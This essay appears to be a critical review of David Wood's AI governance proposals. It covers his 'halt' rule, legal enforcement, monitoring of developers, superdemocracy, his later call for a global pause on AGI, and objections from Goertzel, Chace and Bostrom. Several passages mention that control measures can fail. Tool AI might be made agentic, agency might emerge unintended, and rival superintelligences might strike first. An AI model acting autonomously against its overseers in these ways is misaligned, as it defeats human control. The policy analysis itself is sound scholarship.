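"Halt development if principles are not upheld" applies when developers cannot carry out a principle adequately and something blocks their attempts to fix the problem. Before then, Wood expects developers to tell users about the shortfall, and he wants someone to supply the missing staff, equipment or money. These earlier steps are essential because he admits that any real system is likely to fall short in several ways, and almost all development would stop if every shortfall required a halt. Whether a halt is required therefore depends largely on the meaning of "adequately", which Wood does not define in Transpolitica's *Evolution and enforcement*.

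### A worked example

Wood does not apply all five of these principles to a single system. The following example is invented, and its judgements are an interpretation of his text.

Suppose a company has a large neural network that its engineers cannot fully explain. It first uses the network to draft replies to customers' complaints, and staff read each reply before sending it. Wood's exception for opaque systems covers this use because a bad draft harms few people, staff can catch it, and the company can switch the service off. The company should still specify what a reply must never contain, such as another customer's details, and test the network against that list. It should log the drafts and investigate if staff begin rejecting unusually many of them. It should also give staff enough time to read each draft, since they cannot check replies properly if they approve one every two seconds.

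The company then proposes to let the network control the switches on a national electricity grid. Wood's exception no longer applies. A wrong command could spread a blackout across the country within seconds. Engineers cannot test every combination of weather, demand and equipment failure, an alarm might sound only after the lights had gone out, and operators could not approve each command in time.

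His principles would first require the company to try to fix the plan. The network could advise human operators instead of acting alone. Or engineers could place a simple, thoroughly checked controller between the network and the switches to block any unsafe command. If the company could find no adequate safeguard, or its managers refused to pay for one, it would have to stop the grid project, but it could go on drafting replies to complaints.

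Wood's rule is harder to interpret if the company wants to train a much larger network that will help design its own successors. He would halt "the technology in question", which could mean one use of a network or a whole line of research. He also warns against scaling up an opaque system until its failures could be ruinous. That favours the broader meaning here, under which a halt would cover training as well as release.

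The company might reply that it has corrected every failure so far. To judge that reply, a regulator would need to know how badly the larger network could fail, which is hard because the network is opaque. Wood's exception, though easy to apply to modest systems, is therefore hard to apply to the ones he fears most. His principle on fat tails at least gives the regulator a reason not to rely on the company's record.

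### The Toyota cord and the law

Wood concedes that readers may find the halt rule shocking, and he defends it with the example of Toyota, which let any production-line worker who noticed a significant fault pull a cord to stop production. Output fell in the short term, but the stoppage drew wide attention to the fault, and quality and reliability improved. According to Wood, Toyota's executives realised that this gave the company a competitive advantage.

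The Toyota example is a good argument for letting employees raise the alarm, but it gives little reason to expect AI companies to halt voluntarily. Toyota bore much of the cost of its defects, through repairs and lost customers, and its engineers could usually fix a faulty part and restart the line. An AI company that stopped because it could not explain its network might wait for years while rivals took its customers and staff, and much of the harm it prevented would have fallen on other people. OpenAI did briefly halt its own frontier training in 2026, but Wood's rule would keep a developer stopped until it could meet the principles again. Wood accepts that companies may fear losing ground to faster competitors, and that some will think their products too special for the rules.

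Wood therefore wants legal penalties, like those for breaking safety rules or publishing false accounts. He expects rich companies to resist by keeping their plans secret and buying the support of "tame politicians", and he thinks only democratic politics can match the companies' power. His precedents are American antitrust laws from the 1890s onwards, which weakened monopolies in railways, steel, tobacco and oil, and laws against unsafe food and fraudulent medicines. These show that democracies can restrain powerful companies. But those laws were mostly responses to harm that people could already see, whereas Wood wants legislators to act before an irreversible failure.

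National laws would also leave companies worried about foreign rivals. In Transpolitica's *Key success factors*, Wood proposes starting with a small group of countries, such as the G7, and then expanding. Participating countries would cut off resources to anyone who broke the rules, in any country. The G7 does not include China, so starting there would initially leave some of the strongest competitors outside the agreement.

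### Trustable monitoring

Enforcers would also have to find out who was breaking the rules. Wood's plan for this, in Transpolitica's *Trustable monitoring*, begins with weapons of mass destruction. He quotes a mock law from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Wood wants the authorities to watch for people who plan mass destruction and developers who risk causing it unintentionally. He compares these developers to drunk drivers, who cannot claim a right to privacy when the police stop and breathalyse them.

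Wood compares the monitoring to police stopping a driver whose car is already moving erratically, which makes it sound milder than it would be. In his chapter on success factors, he calls for "pervasive surveillance", which would cover people who had given no sign of breaking any rule. He also compares the monitors to doctors, lawyers and IT staff, whom society trusts with private information. He concedes that there is an important difference, because patients agree to share their records with a doctor, while a would-be bomber hides his plans. The monitors would therefore have to keep some methods secret, and he expects people who distrust officials to wonder what else the monitors were hiding.

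Wood's safeguard is a separation of powers. One body would monitor AI, a second would oversee the first, and elected representatives would supervise the second. Journalists, researchers and courts could challenge any of them. He gives the example of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, which answers to its own internal supervisors, an independent commissioner and a parliamentary committee. An organisation that monitored AI across borders would also need overseers, but Wood does not say who they would be.

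He has the same worry about enforcement in general. In Transpolitica's *Growing a coalition of the willing*, he cites Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt, and asks who would stop a central authority from misusing its power to police his principles. His answer is "a coalition of the willing", in which parliaments would put parts of the principles into law, voters would remove politicians who broke their promises, and bodies such as the European Union, the African Union and parts of the United Nations would have key roles. Project managers would make sure the coalition acted rather than just talked. Supporters can see from this where they might help, but Wood does not say who could order a particular company to stop, or who would hear its appeal.

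### Superdemocracy

Wood relies on better politics to make enforcers both strong and trustworthy. He had already argued for this in Transpolitica's *Transcending Politics* (2018), which covers work, health, energy, markets and democracy as well as AI. In its first chapter, *Vision and roadmap*, he calls fixing politics "the central challenge of our time". His goal is "superdemocracy", which he defines as the active involvement of the entire population in decisions and in the full benefits of transhumanism.

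In Transpolitica's *Uplifting politics*, Wood lists ten ways technology could help politics. Software could check politicians' facts and logic as they speak. Citizens could use "liquid voting" to lend their vote on a subject to someone they trust, and randomly chosen assemblies could examine difficult questions. A "House of AI" would comment on proposed laws and suggest revisions. Wood also wants political parties to lose their dominance, because he thinks they encourage mistrust and make politicians hide what they know.

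Some critics fear that regulation would do more harm than the problems it is meant to solve. Wood agrees that regulators are often out of touch, slow or under the influence of dominant companies, and concludes that governments should recruit better ones. He endorses a proposal by the security expert Bruce Schneier to create a proper career path for technologists in public service. But several of Wood's ten tools rely on AI, and governments might have to get them from the companies they were trying to restrain. In Transpolitica's *Towards abundant democracy*, he accepts that AI could also help self-serving leaders to persist with bad decisions.

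The scheme also looks circular, because Wood needs wise and trusted politics to make powerful technology safe, but expects powerful technology to help produce that politics. Samantha Atkins, an early reader of his manifesto *Sustainable Superabundance*, objected that superdemocracy requires "saner, much wiser people" and that nobody has the means to produce them. She also feared stagnation while innovators waited for the majority's permission. In Transpolitica's *There's more to democracy than voting* (2019), Wood replied that groups should run their own projects freely until these affect other people. He also predicted that public opinion would change so much that the 2020s could become "the decade of transhumanism". Yet when he planned his next book, *RAFT 2035*, for January 2020, he made the word "transhumanist" less prominent because it provoked hostile reactions.

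Wood (2018), in *Pragmatically envisioning better humans*, answers the charge of circularity more fully. He argues that people and society can improve together, so neither has to come first. Some people could start by improving their characters with help from smart drugs, brain stimulation or software that offers timely advice. They would then make somewhat wiser policy decisions, which would improve society and so make it easier for more people to change.

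This answers the logical objection, because a cycle of improvement can start small. But Wood does not show that it would move fast enough, or in the right direction. He thinks technology and business are currently making politics worse, so the cycle could also run in reverse. In 2018 he was asking what politics could achieve in about a dozen years, which would be by about 2030. He gave AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by that year. In August 2025, on dw2, he was still describing people as too tribal, too overconfident and too quick to judge.

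Wood could better answer the charge of circularity by citing his own precedents. American politics in the 1890s produced antitrust law without anything like superdemocracy. Existing governments could also make developers disclose known risks, hold them liable for recklessness and pay for independent reviewers. Pervasive monitoring and a worldwide power to halt projects would need far more public trust, and the charge still counts against those parts of the scheme.

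### Reception

Most published comment on *The Singularity Principles* comes from supporters. Before publication, Wood asked his blog readers for endorsements to use in publicity. The book's publicity blurb includes seven, among them one from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who called the book an excellent introduction to AI safety, and one from the science fiction writer David Brin. Danaylov (2022) praised the book as "one-of-a-kind" when introducing *David Wood on the Singularity Principles*, a friendly two-hour interview. The education company Singularity (2022) also interviewed Wood for its podcast.

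The book appears to have had no independent critical review. The nearest thing to criticism came from Calum Chace, Wood's podcast co-host. London Futurists' notes on an episode about the book describe Chace as "in part, unconvinced". He saw three routes to a good outcome: luck, a technical method of controlling or aligning AI, and merging human minds with machines. Wood proposed "solving morality" as a fourth. He cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as evidence that people can agree on general moral principles, and suggested starting with narrower questions such as facial recognition and autonomous weapons. Chace replied that the declaration is very broad and that governments often ignore it. In *Taking back control of the singularity*, Chace adds that a good outcome for a utilitarian may be a very bad one for a Christian or a Buddhist, and he doubts that philosophers could settle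 such disputes within a few decades.

Chace is probably right about the philosophers, but most of the 21 principles do not depend on them. People who disagree about the good life can still agree that a developer should disclose known faults or stop work on a system nobody can control. His doubt is a bigger problem for "Question desirability" and for any attempt to decide what a superintelligence should value.

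## Why does Wood now want a pause, and could one work?

In August 2025 Wood wrote that his biggest priority was now a global pause on developing and deploying any new type of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI. Previously, it had been working out how to govern AGI as it comes into existence. The pause would last until people had good reason to be highly confident that the AGI they went on to build would be a "BGI" (Beneficial General Intelligence) rather than a catastrophic one. His book already told developers to halt a project that failed his principles, but others could carry on, whereas a pause would halt frontier work across the whole field.

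### From governing AGI to pausing it

Wood considered a ban on AGI in 2022 and decided against it. In Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?*, a late chapter of *The Singularity Principles*, he says a worldwide ban is conceivable if somebody convincingly shows that AGI would be too risky even under his principles. Many people would hate to give up the hope that AGI will solve problems such as cancer and climate change, which he illustrates with DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis. They might accept the loss if narrow AI and nanotechnology could solve those problems instead.

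Wood's main difficulty with a ban on AGI was that nobody could say where ordinary AI ends and AGI begins. In 2021 four DeepMind researchers had suggested that training agents by trial and error to maximise a reward might be enough to produce general intelligence. Most AI researchers disagreed, but Wood thought it rash to rule the idea out, so a safe ban would have to restrict the scaling of such systems. Almost any other improvement to AI might also bring AGI closer, and he thought it "extremely unlikely" that the world could halt all that work. He proposed requiring developers to match their effort on AI's capabilities with effort on its safety, including research on how to detect a system that is approaching AGI.

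Wood changed his mind in stages. In November 2024, just after Donald Trump won back the American presidency, he argued in *A bump on the road* (Wood, 2024) that powerful leaders everywhere share an interest in preventing superintelligence, and that AI without general intelligence could give them the economic benefits they want. By April 2025 he was drafting a campaign for international coordination but rejected "Pause AI" as a slogan because it was "too negative". Four months later, he had made a pause his priority.

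In the August post, Wood explains what he wants more clearly than why he changed his mind. He says his views "evolved" while he worked on related projects, including interviews for *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a book by Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project. One reader, Bill Trowbridge, told him developers would probably keep improving AI until it became AGI. Wood replied that people do not give up every time a problem is hard, and recommended *A Narrow Path*, a set of proposals from the campaign group ControlAI. In 2022 he had treated the missing dividing line as a reason to choose another policy, but by 2025 he treated it as a problem still to be solved.

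A table in the same post gives a more substantial reason for the change. Governance may move too slowly, and rivalry between developers could undermine it, whereas a pause gives safety researchers more time. Wood also lists the drawbacks of a pause, including defectors, "black market" AGI and a halt that never ends.

### The probability diagram

Wood summed up the case for pausing in a diagram he posted on social media. He saw about a 2/3 chance that the world would "come to its senses" and pause, and calculated a 1/12 chance that it would be relatively unchanged in 2045. He called these ballpark estimates. He thinks sustainable superabundance is much more likely if the world pauses and catastrophe much more likely if it rushes, though either outcome could follow either choice.

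Even if the whole 1/12 belonged to worlds that pause, it would be only one in eight of them (1/12 ÷ 2/3), so Wood does not expect a pause to keep the world as it is. He thinks AI only modestly more capable than 2025's systems could bring superabundance if people used it wisely.

The overall chance of catastrophe, P(doom), is a weighted sum:

P(doom) = P(pause) × P(doom | pause) + P(rush) × P(doom | rush)

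The vertical bar means "given", and P(rush) is 1 − P(pause). One commenter told Wood that P(pause) was 0.01. To see the effect of such a low value, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent after a pause and 60 per cent in a rush. These two figures are invented and are not Wood's.

- With Wood's 2/3, P(doom) is (2/3 × 0.15) + (1/3 × 0.60) = 0.30.
- With the commenter's 0.01, it is (0.01 × 0.15) + (0.99 × 0.60) = 0.5955, or about 60 per cent.

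In this example, the commenter's figure roughly doubles P(doom) but makes a pause no less desirable. A pause would still cut the risk from 60 per cent to 15 per cent. Each percentage point that campaigners added to P(pause) would lower P(doom) by 0.45 of a point, whether they started from 1 per cent or 66 per cent.

The low figure matters more for how campaigners should spend their time. If they cannot raise it, they would do better to make the rush less deadly through the kind of governance that Wood no longer puts first. The calculation also depends on a pause reducing the risk. A badly enforced pause might stop careful developers while reckless ones continue, and P(doom | pause) could then be the larger of the two.

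### Five steps and small agreements

Wood proposes five steps towards a pause:

1. Show beyond denial that superintelligent AI could cause disaster within decades or even years, so that the public treats the subject as urgent.
2. Identify bottlenecks in the production of AI, such as large clusters of chips and the few companies with unique roles in making the most advanced ones.
3. Set up independent monitors and auditors, and tamperproof ways to shut systems down remotely.
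4. Explain how these controls would deliver the benefits of superintelligence more reliably than a race.
5. Start with simple agreements among a few signatories, and strengthen them as public understanding grows.

Wood's precedent is nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. He argues that this fear, which scientists first raised in the 1980s, helped American and Soviet leaders turn away from ever more dangerous arsenals. It is a good example of rivals accepting limits because the same danger threatened both, but the two governments were limiting weapons they already had and could count, and they kept thousands of them. Wood's pause would require governments to forgo something that nobody has yet built. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, adds that nuclear weapons never promised great economic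 benefits, and that a pause would mean a rich country asking poorer ones to give up a technology that was improving their lives.

Wood had worked out the last of the five steps in most detail in April 2025. The first agreement might be as small as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. This starting point is realistic, because Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over those decisions in November 2024, but it is very far from a pause. Later agreements would prohibit some ways of developing AI. Wood wants unanimous agreement among representatives of the places where the most powerful developers work, and compares these representatives to a jury that can start again with new members if it deadlocks. But jurors have no stake in the verdict, whereas a country's new negotiators would usually represent the same interests as the old ones.

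Governments would enforce the agreements at home like other laws, and would impose economic sanctions on countries that refused to sign or signed in bad faith. Wood thinks the G7, China and India, together with countries such as Australia, South Korea and Brazil, would be enough to make this work. Including China corrects a weakness in his book, which suggested starting with the G7. In his November 2024 post he had already said that an agreement must begin with the United States and China, because promises from countries that could not build superintelligence achieve little. The plan therefore fails if either government refuses.

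Wood would add reputation scores for people, companies and countries, based on how well their actions match the agreed principles. Others would shun those with poor scores, along with anyone who ignored the scores when choosing a supplier or partner. This might work on a company that depends on its customers' trust, but it would work less well on one whose customers could not manage without its AI. The standards would come from "a grand open conversation", which leaves powerful companies plenty of opportunity to influence them.

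He has also looked to the United Nations. In May 2025 he publicised a report on AGI written for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. Glenn chaired the expert panel, whose members included Yoshua Bengio and Jaan Tallinn. The panel recommended a global observatory to give early warnings, a certification system, an international convention with red lines, and a study of a possible UN agency. Wood doubts that the Assembly will ever give the subject enough attention, but in August he suggested that a debate there might lead some countries to call for a pause if they saw no prospect of licensing AGI in time.

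### Would anyone comply?

Wood has answered most of the practical objections at least briefly.

| Objection | Wood's reply |
|---|---|
| Some AI organisations are ungovernable | Governments can control any organisation if the public or political will is strong enough, and powerful American and Chinese companies already obey national controls |
| Small laboratories will carry on regardless | They are unlikely to have enough computing power to make the breakthroughs first |
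| Leaders will not give up sovereignty | They can remain masters at home as long as they accept a shared safety framework |
| Enforcement requires a world dictatorship | Agreements can start small, and courts, the media and opposition parties can restrain the enforcers |
| People will not give up the benefits of AGI | Safer kinds of AI can provide them |

His answer about ungovernable organisations is sound, but the disagreement then becomes whether the will exists. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible" because of geopolitical change, weak institutions and the imbalance between governments and companies. It says lasting governance may emerge only in response to a crisis.

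Waiting for a crisis would be dangerous. *Notes from BGI24* (Wood, 2024) describes how about a dozen people discussed that idea at a summit on beneficial AGI. After a near miss, people might conclude that humanity is lucky, or demand bad measures because nobody had prepared good ones. The disaster might also spread until nobody was left to learn from it. Wood would prefer a credible fictional catastrophe, such as the one in the 1983 nuclear-war film *The Day After*.

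The group's discussion also weakens his answer about small laboratories. Better algorithms will let developers build powerful AI with less hardware, and the hardware will become easier to make. Controls on chips would therefore delay powerful AI, but each year of a pause would require closer surveillance of more people. The group expected many people to reject this as too intrusive.

### Can safer AI deliver the benefits?

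Wood thinks people will rebel if they hear only "pause" or "sacrifice". In November 2025 he therefore argued for developing advanced AI that people can understand and that has no autonomy or will of its own, but that could still quickly deliver what people want from AGI, including rejuvenation. His examples include Bengio's "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world, and "Tool AI", a term favoured by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He also mentions predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks.

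He compares these systems to clean energy. Campaigners had to plead with people to make sacrifices for the climate while dirty energy was cheaper, but people will switch to save money once clean energy costs less. Wood expects AI developers to give up their present methods in the same way when safer ones can deliver the benefits. He was still making this case a year later in his interview with Rossi MacDermant, who directed listeners to ControlAI and several groups that campaign for a pause.

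Wood admits that the comparison is too simple. Powerful interests defend the status quo in both industries, and it is hard to separate safe advanced AI from dangerous AI. He adds that transparency and lack of autonomy are not "silver bullets". His discussion group had noticed in 2024 that a person can easily make a passive AI part of a larger system that acts, by connecting it to another AI or by carrying out its advice. Agency might also emerge in a system without its designers intending it.

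The comparison has two further weaknesses. A solar panel supplies the same electricity as a coal plant, but a tool that waits for human approval is a different product from an agent that finishes the job alone. One coal-fired power station also adds only a little to global warming, whereas one developer who kept building autonomous AGI could cause the entire catastrophe. Safer AI could make a pause more popular but could not replace it, because even if nearly every developer switched willingly, governments would still have to stop the rest.

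There is some evidence that narrow AI could deliver the benefits people hope for from AGI. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, transformed a field of biology without general intelligence. But Wood has yet to show that such systems could deliver all of those benefits.

### Goertzel and the Beneficial AGI summits

Goertzel founded SingularityNET and helped popularise the term AGI. He started the summits on beneficial AGI in Panama City in 2024. The working group that Wood joined in 2024 went through thirteen ideas for preventing a catastrophe and ended up "pretty despondent". The only idea in his notes without an objection was to use narrow AI to look for better ideas.

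Goertzel has long opposed pausing. When the Future of Life Institute called for a halt to training the largest models, Goertzel (2023), in *Don’t Shut Down AI Development*, wanted developers to open up their work instead. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he calls halting development "next to impossible by this point" and fears that alarm will push it underground or into the hands of a small elite. He thinks an AGI that thousands or millions of people build and govern together is less likely to have a narrow, destructive goal. He also argues that more intelligent creatures tend to be more compassionate, as mammals are compared with reptiles, but Wood has never trusted intelligence to bring goodness.

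In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*, Goertzel argues that inspectors could enforce a pause only if AGI needed giant computing centres, which they could find and watch. He is designing his system, Hyperon, to run on ordinary computers around the world with no central owner. It combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, and he says people will be able to inspect its reasoning. Anyone could copy the code, but he expects a copy to fall behind because it would lack the network's shared knowledge and continual improvements.

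Goertzel acknowledges that an attacker might need only a brief lead in one field, such as engineering a pathogen. He also acknowledges that a state might rebuild enough of the network for its own use, and that the richest participants might take over the network's governance.

If Hyperon or something like it reaches AGI, Wood's controls on chips will fail. Goertzel himself does not treat that success as certain, and the strongest AI still comes from companies with enormous computing centres, so controlling chips is still useful for now. Goertzel's objection is also partly self-fulfilling, because he is trying to build the technology that would make a pause unenforceable. Governments could still enforce a law against him, since SingularityNET is a public organisation with known leaders.

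Wood and Goertzel both distrust opaque neural networks and secretive companies, and both want the wider public to have a say in AGI. But Wood also wants governments to have the power to stop dangerous projects, and he wants AI to remain a tool, whereas Goertzel wants to create self-improving minds with "moral agency". Wood nevertheless lists AI on ASI:Chain, the decentralised network on which Goertzel plans to run Hyperon, among the possible safer alternatives. This is odd, because a self-improving mind would still be autonomous on a transparent network.

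Wood holds positions at SingularityNET, the LEV Foundation and Glenn's Millennium Project, and he recommends work by all three as part of the answer to AGI. His arguments may still be right, but his praise for their work is not independent evidence.

### The Oligarch Control Problem

Wood uses the term "Oligarch Control Problem" for the danger from the few people who will own near-AGI systems, a danger that remains even if the systems themselves are perfectly safe. He expects most people to lose their economic power when AGI arrives, and everyone to lose decision-making power when superintelligence arrives.

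Wood rejects the hope that rival oligarchs, or rival superintelligences, would keep one another in check. He argues that any of them might strike first if it feared that another was about to gain a brief advantage. He also rejects the hope that moral teaching would restrain the oligarchs or that careful programming would restrain the superintelligences, because he thinks either could fail when survival was at stake. He wants people to act well beforehand, because they will have no leverage afterwards.

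If he is right, a pause must begin before AGI rather than when superintelligence is close, since an AGI that obeyed its owners could already leave everyone else at their mercy. The same reasoning counts against relying on Tool AI, because an oligarch would want a capable, obedient tool. A pause alone would not solve this problem. The companies with the strongest systems when it began would keep them, and the pause would protect them from new competitors.

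### Ageing and the pressure to rush

In February 2026 Wood proposed using longevity research to weaken one motive for rushing towards superintelligence. Some enthusiasts argue that ageing is certain to kill people, whereas superintelligence only might, and that each day of delay means about 100,000 more deaths. Wood hypothesises that despair about ageing makes people tolerate more risk from AI, and that credible progress against ageing would make them tolerate less. He presents longevity research as an addition to AI regulation and "selective AI pauses", not as a replacement for them.

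The LEV Foundation hopes to make that progress with mice. Its second large experiment, now in a pilot phase, will combine eight treatments that repair different kinds of bodily damage. The mice are 18 months old and would normally live to about 30 months, and the researchers hope that some combination will at least double the time they have left. In an earlier experiment with four treatments, the benefits added up but fell short of that target. Wood thinks success is more likely in a third experiment, finishing by the end of 2030.

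The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a serious case for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people already alive, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Wood wants to pause before anyone builds AGI, for as long as safety requires. Bostrom also warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

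An effective treatment for ageing would undermine the comparison with surgery, because the patient would no longer be dying, but extending the lives of mice would not be enough. In Wood's hopeful scenario, routine treatments in 2035 make older people at least five years younger biologically, and a frail person of eighty might still prefer to gamble on superintelligence. Wood offers no evidence of how many AI developers are hurrying because of ageing, and he accepts that profit, prestige and geopolitics also drive them. The experiments may well deserve funding for the sake of human health, but they could come too late to slow AI, since Wood wants the pause to begin before they are likely to succeed.
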